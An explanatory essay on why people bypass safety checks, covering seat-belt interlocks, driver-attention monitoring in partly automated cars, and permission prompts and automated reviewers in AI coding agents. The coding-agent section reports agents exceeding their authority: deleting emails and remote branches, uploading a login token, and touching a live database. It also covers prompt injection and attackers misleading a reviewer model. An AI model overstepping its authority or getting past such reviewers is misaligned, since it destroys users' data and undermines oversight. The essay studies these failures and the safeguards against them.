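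Bearing the risk themselves gave users a strong reason to be careful, but it did not make the software any safer, as the 2019 overdose illustrates. It also limited the harm to others only partly, because 236 of the 558 Loop users in the study were under 14, and their parents presumably decided to expose them to the risk. Those parents did have a strong reason to watch the readings closely, and a glucose monitor can reveal a bad dose in time for someone to act.

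No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The better replacement and the shared testing seem to have produced the benefit, while quick feedback and personal risk limited the damage from mistakes.

The same argument should justify bypassing another safeguard only if there is evidence that the block causes serious harm and that the replacement works better. Errors should show up before they become irreversible and fall mainly on people who have accepted the risk. Other people should also be able to inspect the workaround. A nurse who scans a copied wristband fails the last two conditions, because the patient bears the risk and the record hides what happened. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to meet a legitimate need may bear the risk personally but have nothing like a glucose monitor to reveal a wrong answer.

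A regulator can't easily tell in advance which workarounds meet these conditions, and a rule that exempted self-declared experts would also exempt people who had overestimated their skill. Under the interoperable categories, the regulator avoided that problem by assessing the devices instead of their owners. But it took about eleven years to get from Lewis and Leibrand's first program to the clearance of a pump that ran the Loop algorithm.

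## Attention warnings in partly automated cars

A car that steers itself on the motorway still depends on its driver to notice what the software misses, so it has to check that the driver is watching. Some drivers defeat this check. In a similar conflict in the US in 1974, people who objected to a device that made them wear seat belts got rid of it for everyone.

### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

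Before 1972, only about a fifth of people in American cars wore a lap belt when they had one, and one in twenty wore a shoulder belt. Cars built from January 1972 flashed a light and buzzed if someone in the front was unbelted. People often silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, would have preferred airbags. When it became clear that these would take longer, the agency ordered ignition interlocks in all 1974 models as an interim measure. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the driver was seated and had fastened the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A warning also sounded if anyone undid a belt during the trip.

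NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. In the one study it had funded, rental-car drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and about 50% with a buzzer, but the difference was not reliable. About a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

That was a good forecast. For *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) observed traffic in 19 US cities for NHTSA and interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars by phone. A third (33%) said that someone had disabled their interlock, usually by unplugging the sensor that detected a person in the seat. Another 13% left it working but tricked it at least some of the time, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. Many of the rest would have liked to disable theirs, and most of those had not got round to it.

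In the interviews, 59% of drivers said they had an unfavourable impression of the interlock. Among those who bypassed it, about a quarter mentioned inconvenience and a quarter discomfort, while only about one in nine said they were opposed on principle. Not everyone who disliked the interlock bypassed it, since 41% of the drivers who usually wore both belts disliked it too.

Many of the complaints were about the belt itself, which rubbed people's necks or locked before they had pulled it out far enough. The interlock was also unreliable. Nearly a fifth of drivers reported a fault, and 9% had a car that would not start even after they had buckled up. Like the nurses whose scanners failed, these drivers could be blocked even when they followed the rule.

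### Belt use despite the bypassing

Even though so many interlocks were not working, people in 1974 cars wore belts far more often than people in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. The Transportation Research Board reports results from Robertson (1975), who observed drivers at 138 sites in six areas. Westefeld and Phillips counted front-seat passengers as well as drivers. The table shows the share of people wearing at least a lap belt.

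| Survey | 1974 cars (interlock) | 1973 cars (buzzer) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson | 59% | 28% | 31 |
| Westefeld and Phillips, February 1974 | 76% | 27% | 49 |
| Westefeld and Phillips, October 1974 | 51% | 28% | 23 |

The interlock may not explain all of the gap in belt use, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt that joined the lap and shoulder straps. But the gap did not arise only because belt-wearers bought new cars. Westefeld and Phillips found 1,284 drivers who seldom or never wore a belt in another car they owned or used to own, and 52% of them wore one in their 1974 car.

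The gap more than halved between February and October. Interlocks developed more faults as they aged, and drivers had more time to learn to defeat them. Among people who had owned their car for up to six months, 30% reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned theirs for 15 to 18 months.

People who drove more, and so were more exposed to crashes, were also more likely to have a disabled interlock. The share was 43% among those who drove at least 20,000 miles a year and 28% among those who drove under 10,000. The overall bypass rate therefore understates the protection lost, as in the net protection model when people who bypass a safety feature have above-average risk.

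### How Congress ended the requirement

*A No to Belts and Bags* (Time, 1974) reported that House members, impressed by the volume and vehemence of voters' letters, voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. It predicted that future historians would be amazed at how furious loud buzzing had made Americans. The final bill banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers.

In October 1974, little more than a year after the seat belt interlock requirement took effect, President Gerald Ford signed the bill that ended it. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford called the interlock's goal laudable but said forcing people to buckle up was an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He also urged all Americans to wear their belts.

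NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version wore both belts, against 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The light and chime were still required in 2004.

Repeal probably reduced protection more than individual bypassing did. When President Ford signed the bill, belt use was still 23 percentage points higher in interlock cars than in 1973 cars, and drivers of later models never got that benefit. Repeal also removed the safeguard from people who had accepted it. In the phone survey, 39% of drivers had a working interlock and did not want to bypass it.

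But the benefit might not have lasted. Automotive Fleet describes a later survey in which belt use was 29.2% in 1974 cars, 24.2% in 1975 cars and 21.1% in 1976 cars. Belt use had usually been higher in newer cars, so the reversed order suggests that the interlock still had some effect. By then, though, use in the 1974 cars was far below the levels in the table. Repeal may have encouraged more owners to disconnect their interlocks, or they might have done so anyway.

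The backlash against the device made NHTSA and carmakers wary of any technology that the public might find too intrusive, and the Transportation Research Board found that they were still wary almost 30 years later. Belt use had reached 75% by 2002, largely because states had passed and enforced laws requiring belts. Americans thus came to obey a rule backed by fines after rejecting a machine that enforced much the same behaviour.

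### Why and how a car checks its driver

Partial automation controls a car's steering and speed. The driver does the rest of the driving and is responsible for spotting hazards, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the US.

Supervising a partly automated car is hard because most of the time nothing happens. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied people using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove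 without automation.

Carmakers check attention mainly with a torque sensor in the steering wheel, which detects the slight turning force of a driver's hand, or a cabin camera, which can follow the driver's eyes and head. If the system finds no sign of attention, it gives a reminder, then louder and more visible warnings. In the version of Tesla's Autopilot that IIHS later tested, the system finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could still drive home without Autopilot, so the lockout was much less restrictive than the interlock.

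### Learning the timing of the warnings

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied only on the torque sensor and prompted drivers to turn the wheel slightly. They could also clear the prompt by tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial.

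The volunteers drove a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. In 72 cases they were too slow and the warnings escalated. Sixteen of those cases ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore reminders before the warnings escalated. Around each reminder, they more often looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner once the reminder stopped. A manager who saw only the drop in escalations would wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive, just as a hospital ward's scanning figures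 were misleading when copied wristbands improved them.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that carmakers need better safeguards to ensure that drivers are also paying attention. Drivers can come to nudge the wheel by reflex, much as people with approval fatigue carelessly click to approve requests. The effect of reminders on crashes is less clear. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so a reminder that interrupts a long lapse may help a little even if the driver soon looks away again.

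About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. These were false alarms about the driver's hands and could understandably have annoyed drivers. Some may still have been justified as warnings about attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

In the Volvo study, researchers lent 29 people a 2017 S90 for four weeks. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which had updated attention reminders, showed no such increase, but it was distracted more than 30%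 of the time throughout the month.

### Devices, recalls and cameras

Some drivers wanted to stop the reminders altogether, and companies sold them devices to do it. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced a cease and desist letter to the seller of one, the Autopilot Buddy, marketed as a "nag reduction device". The agency told the company to confirm that it had stopped selling the product in the US. NHTSA had also targeted businesses in February 1974, when it said in a letter that dealers could not disconnect interlocks in connection with a sale (NHTSA, 1974). It supported a bill that would have barred repair businesses, but not owners, from disabling safety equipment.

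In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the problem has continued. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. Some of the concern is about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that can obey traffic signals and change lanes but still needs a driver who is paying attention.

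*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars now track eyes and head movement as well as steering, but that owners have found ways to fool the camera. One owner admitted to sleeping while the system drove and said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". The videos of sleeping drivers show that evasion is possible but not how common it is, because people don't post videos of uneventful, attentive drives.

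Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, has asked whether NHTSA tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed. He also objected to a prompt that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. He wants the agency to make sure a safeguard works, whereas Congress made it drop one in 1974.

A camera can also fail when nobody tries to fool it. The NTSB investigated two 2024 crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Three people died, all drivers of other vehicles. Neither the Ford drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reports that the driver in Texas was looking for a charging station and only glanced at the road. The driver in Pennsylvania appeared to be focused on a phone held on top of the steering wheel.

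NTSB (2026) found that Ford's monitoring missed glances away from the road and could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or an object in front of it. It concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. In these cases, protection was lost because the monitoring caught few lapses in attention, and drivers had no need to bypass it.

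Advertising can also undermine the warnings. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretended to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Drivers who have seen such an ad may well find a reminder to watch the road excessive.

### Annoyance and being filmed

A reminder interrupts the driver, while a cabin camera also watches them, and a driver may object to one but not the other. The Autopilot Buddy, sold as a way to reduce nagging, disabled a feature that checked for hands on the wheel but did not film the driver. The product is therefore evidence that the reminders annoyed drivers, not that drivers had privacy objections.

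Recent videos suggest that other owners want to do what the attention check exists to prevent. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes owners sleeping, playing games, watching television and working on laptops, then posting the videos for attention. Their wishes are a poor reason to relax the check, especially as a crash may kill someone else.

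Drivers who post videos of themselves at the wheel may still object to a carmaker's camera. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, choosing to post a clip is quite different from having a carmaker record every trip. Drivers who object to the camera may quietly cover it or never switch the automation on, and so would not appear in these videos.

### Whether better-aimed warnings would reduce evasion

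In principle, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes should work better than a sensor that measures force on the wheel, because it could leave attentive drivers alone and catch those who nudge the wheel while reading. That should reduce evasion if annoyance causes much of it, but if drivers mainly want to sleep or work, more accurate monitoring will only lead them to look for better ways to fool it.

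The IIHS studies cannot settle this. The Volvo drivers with updated reminders did not become more distracted over the month, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers had also begun recruiting only frequent highway drivers, and could not say whether the software explained any difference between the groups. The Tesla videos also do not show that the 2023 recall failed, because that would require counting evasions before and after it.

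Regulators have done little to address this. The NTSB found that the US has no federal performance standards for partial automation and recommended better monitoring of distraction. In Europe, the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 under a United Nations rule, after 18 months and 1.6 million kilometres of driving on European roads. Drivers in the Netherlands must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch it on. Popa reports that five more EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. The assessment behind the certificate is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well the monitoring works.

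Seat belts are a better example of how to aim a safeguard more carefully. In 1974, some drivers bypassed the interlock to warm up the engine, work on it or move the car in the driveway. IIHS has since tested a version that lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear until people buckle up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a trial with 32 volunteers in Maryland who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt and admitted that they did not always buckle up. IIHS concluded that the device could increase belt use even among such drivers. With this version, drivers can warm up the engine unbelted, but they still have to buckle up to move the car a few metres up the driveway.

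## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Someone supervising a coding agent has to make decisions, sometimes hundreds in a day, whereas a driver supervising a partly automated car has to show every so often that they are paying attention. A coding agent is an AI model connected to the tools on a programmer's computer. When asked to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program to test the fix, and tries again if it fails. It does much of this work through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the programmer could do at the keyboard, from listing the contents of a folder to erasing it.

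By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to show users a prompt with each proposed file edit or shell command and ask for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default purposefully conservative.

A permission prompt makes an agent wait for approval even if the agent has lost its instruction to wait. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until told. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the agent condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. When it began deleting messages, Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the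 computer. A permission prompt would have stopped the first deletion, provided that Yue read it.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes similar incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager because they were trying to do the job but went further than the user intended. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection).

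SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In 19.2% of the study's test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted. The rate in everyday work may be quite different, but a user who approves everything is taking a risk.

### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, they approved 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many mostly harmless requests.

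The approval rate alone can't establish that users are inattentive. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that users became less careful, or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands. After March, some users also had an automated alternative, so the people who still saw prompts in August may have been a different group.

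Users' settings are better evidence that they had tired of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure counts someone who once silenced prompts for a harmless test command along with someone who always uses bypass mode. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions were probably safe. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can destroy little of value.

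Many users had also weakened the prompts without turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had a rule for a general-purpose program such as Python. A rule allowing Python is almost as permissive, since a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues mention one employee whose settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

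*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that people found the prompts excessive. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said prompts defeated the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read every request and found it exhausting. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

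These practitioners objected to being interrupted, not to losing privacy. Where they did worry about privacy, they worried about what the agent could see, and 61.7% said they would never give one access to sensitive data. A prompt that appears before the agent opens a private file protects the user's privacy. The compliance budget explains the behaviour better than reactance does, because most people seem to have agreed with the purpose of the prompts but lost patience with how many there were.

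Clicking through prompts has contributed to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

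### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

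Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected 6 that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so in this test, adding a human check to the automated one would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

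Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the decline may reflect who was still working by then, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts. But the decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and the automated check's rate did not fall.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts. They also had little to lose, since the files were not their own. Someone working on a live customer database has much more reason to read a deletion command, so careful professionals on real projects may well catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was watching their work, which should have made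 them more careful than usual. To match the automated check, real users would have to catch dangerous commands at more than six times the testers' rate.

People performed much better on a different task in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

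The participants had some advantages over Anthropic's testers, since there were only 18 prompts and they described each action in plain language. The two results also measure different things, because approving an action that exceeds the request is not always a mistake. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

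For another group in the same experiment, a model screened the 18 actions first and asked the user about only 10. These included all seven excessive actions, and people blocked 53.9% of those, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. Cutting the number of prompts by nearly half did not make people more selective, at least over so short a session. An automated check that only refers suspicious actions to the user still depends on the user's judgement, whereas auto mode blocks them by default.

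Under the simple model of net protection, if a quarter of sessions have no prompts and people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they stop about 10% overall (0.75 × 0.136). If everyone left the prompts on, that figure would rise only to 13.6%. Most of the protection was therefore lost while the prompts were on, unlike with the seat-belt interlock.

### Which questions deserve a person's attention

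Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it starts. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage with an agent's questions when asked about what they want done. A plan is usually in ordinary language and arrives before the work begins, and the user has a reason to care about the answer. A request to run one command interrupts other work and often requires technical knowledge to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most real prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format.

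Users could reject plans 13 times as often as single actions without reading them more carefully, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it for any of them. If users would reject each step of a 16-step plan 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject about 39% of such plans. They may also reject a plan because they want a different design, rather than because they spotted a danger.

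People don't always exercise much independence over large decisions either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent to help with a statistical study. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These choices weren't errors, since both options were defensible, but the analysts contributed less of their own judgement than a high rejection rate for plans might suggest.

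A better reason to ask users about plans is that they know what they meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The user can answer quickly if the prompt asks directly about the overwrite, but may not notice it in a line of code.

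In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The researchers recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings only when it can't.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for rationing approval requests, using a mathematical model in which each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention. In the model, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. The paper did not test this on people, but the tester study offers a rough illustration. If fewer prompts kept users at a 17% detection rate instead of 5%, they would stop more dangerous commands as long as the prompts still covered at least about 30% of them. Even then, users would miss most of the dangerous commands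 they were shown, so fewer prompts would help only if something else reviewed the rest.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of the prompts by having a second AI model review actions. The March account describes the process in four steps.

1. Claude Code lets some actions through without review. These include reading and searching files, narrow categories of command that the user has already allowed, and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing anything in Python.
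2. A fast filter checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It gives a yes-or-no answer without explaining its reasoning, and Anthropic has instructed it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again more slowly. It reasons about what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the slower review also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

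The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve a command. Because the reviewer does not see what the agent has read, instructions planted in a web page never reach it. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent if it appears to contain such instructions.

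timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, an introductory guide in Chinese, gives an everyday example. Claude Code had failed to upload the author's draft to the code-hosting site GitHub and suspected that the computer was using the wrong account. It tried to look through the stored passwords to find out, and auto mode blocked it. The agent then gave timwei two commands to run by hand, which solved the problem. The block cost a minute or so and kept the agent out of the passwords.

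Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March, using 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review is there mainly to reduce false alarms. The filter alone would block about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, compared with about 40 for the two together. But the full system also misses more than twice as many overeager actions as the filter alone. The designers accepted a lower catch rate to avoid the frustration that had led people to switch the prompts off, which is sensible if it keeps enough users from bypassing the check.

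The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Overeager actions are also harder to judge than the dangerous commands in the tester study, since they often resemble something the user requested. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

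### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex has a similar design. *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs on the user's computer inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The sandbox typically confines Codex to the current project, and network access is off by default. Codex needs permission only to go outside the sandbox, so the safeguard depends more on limiting damage than on someone judging each command.

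The remaining requests still frustrated users. Trębacz and colleagues write that this led some to switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, and others to approve commands they did not understand. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. The company illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

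In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Anthropic's version missed 17% of real ones, but the companies used different test cases, so these results don't show which version is better. OpenAI also found that attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from damaging the project inside the sandbox.

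The code editor Cursor has its own Auto-review, now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives the same reason for it, that people stop reading after enough prompts. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

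Cursor's reviewer can open files before judging a command, because whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains. In Anthropic's March design, the reviewer could judge a script that the agent had just written, but could not look inside one that was already on the computer. Cursor's approach gives the reviewer more information, but may also expose the reviewer to instructions that someone has planted in a file.

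All three companies concluded, based on their own products, that constant prompts were making users less safe. Their agreement carries some weight because they are competitors, but they also share an interest in selling agents that can work for hours without stopping.

### Auto mode as the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option for some business users. Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and timwei reports that an update on 25 September extended the default to every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a few exceptions that still start with manual prompts, including scripted runs and the configuration for US health-privacy rules. Users can switch back to manual prompts at any time, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

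The March account recommended auto mode for people who were bypassing prompts and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. When auto mode became the default in August, the change also applied to people who had been reading the prompts and had never set a preference. For them, the switch is an improvement only if they were less reliable at reviewing prompts than they thought. The tester study suggests that most were, but it can't identify the minority who were not.

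Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the tester study's artificial setting but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. If one mode's sessions were more likely to be flagged, the comparison could be misleading.

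Outside firms have also tested auto mode, at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial dangerous actions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even in bypass mode, so very few attacks in that test would have succeeded without auto mode.

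The company has a commercial reason to favour the change. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more sets of code changes, and it sells models designed for long, uninterrupted tasks. This makes independent replication of the tester study desirable, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain.

Fewer prompts also mean that a person sees less of what the agent does. Experienced users seem to partly compensate by watching the agent instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions and that this share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to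 The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They may be supervising more actively, or they may be setting harder tasks that go wrong more often.

Watching agents also has limits. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Yue was able to interrupt the email agent only after it had started deleting emails. A person who steps in afterwards can correct a bad edit but cannot take back a password that the agent has published.

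Delegating the decision to one model also changes how mistakes spread. When a tired programmer approves a bad command, the damage usually stays within one company, but a blind spot in the reviewing model affects every user in auto mode, and an attacker who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly. Users would need good records to notice these mistakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access.

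Anthropic's figure of 25% of sessions starting in bypass mode dates from before auto mode became the default. If people bypassed the prompts mainly to avoid interruptions, that share should now be much lower. If it stays near 25%, many of those users probably wanted no check at all, or were already working in isolated environments where they thought they didn't need one.

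## Age and identity checks on websites and chatbots

Programmers who tired of permission prompts mostly minded the interruption, whereas people who refuse age checks more often object to identifying themselves just before they look at something private. Many of them are adults, whom the checks were never meant to keep out. An adult who bypasses a pornography site's check does not directly make children less safe, so the bypass rate among children matters most, though it is also the hardest to measure.

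### What each check reveals

A box marked "I am over 18" reveals almost nothing about a visitor and stops almost nobody. Stronger checks ask for more.

- **Identity document.** The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often along with a live selfie that software matches to the photo. This can establish an exact age, but it also discloses a name and date of birth.
- **Face scan.** Software estimates age from a live image, without needing a name. It can easily mistake a 17-year-old for an adult, so a careful site sets a higher "challenge age" and sends anyone who looks younger to a second check. Liveness detection tries to make sure that the camera sees a real person and not a photograph.
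- **Email lookup.** The user gives an email address, and a checking company estimates the owner's age from other companies' databases.
- **Age prediction.** The service guesses age from how someone uses their account. The user does nothing, but the service has to analyse their behaviour.

Age prediction needs time to work, so it can't stop a child from entering a pornography site. Social media and chatbot companies use it to decide which users should get a more restricted version. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) notes that the most common systems require either a name, email address or phone number, or an image of the user's face.

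### Where American visitors went

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check ages in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them 6–3. Pornhub, the largest site, introduced a check in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with such laws. Its rival XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

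In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google search data to study the effects of state age verification laws. They used data from states without these laws to estimate what searches would have been had the laws not passed, a method called synthetic control. After three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than estimated and searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, were 23.6% higher.

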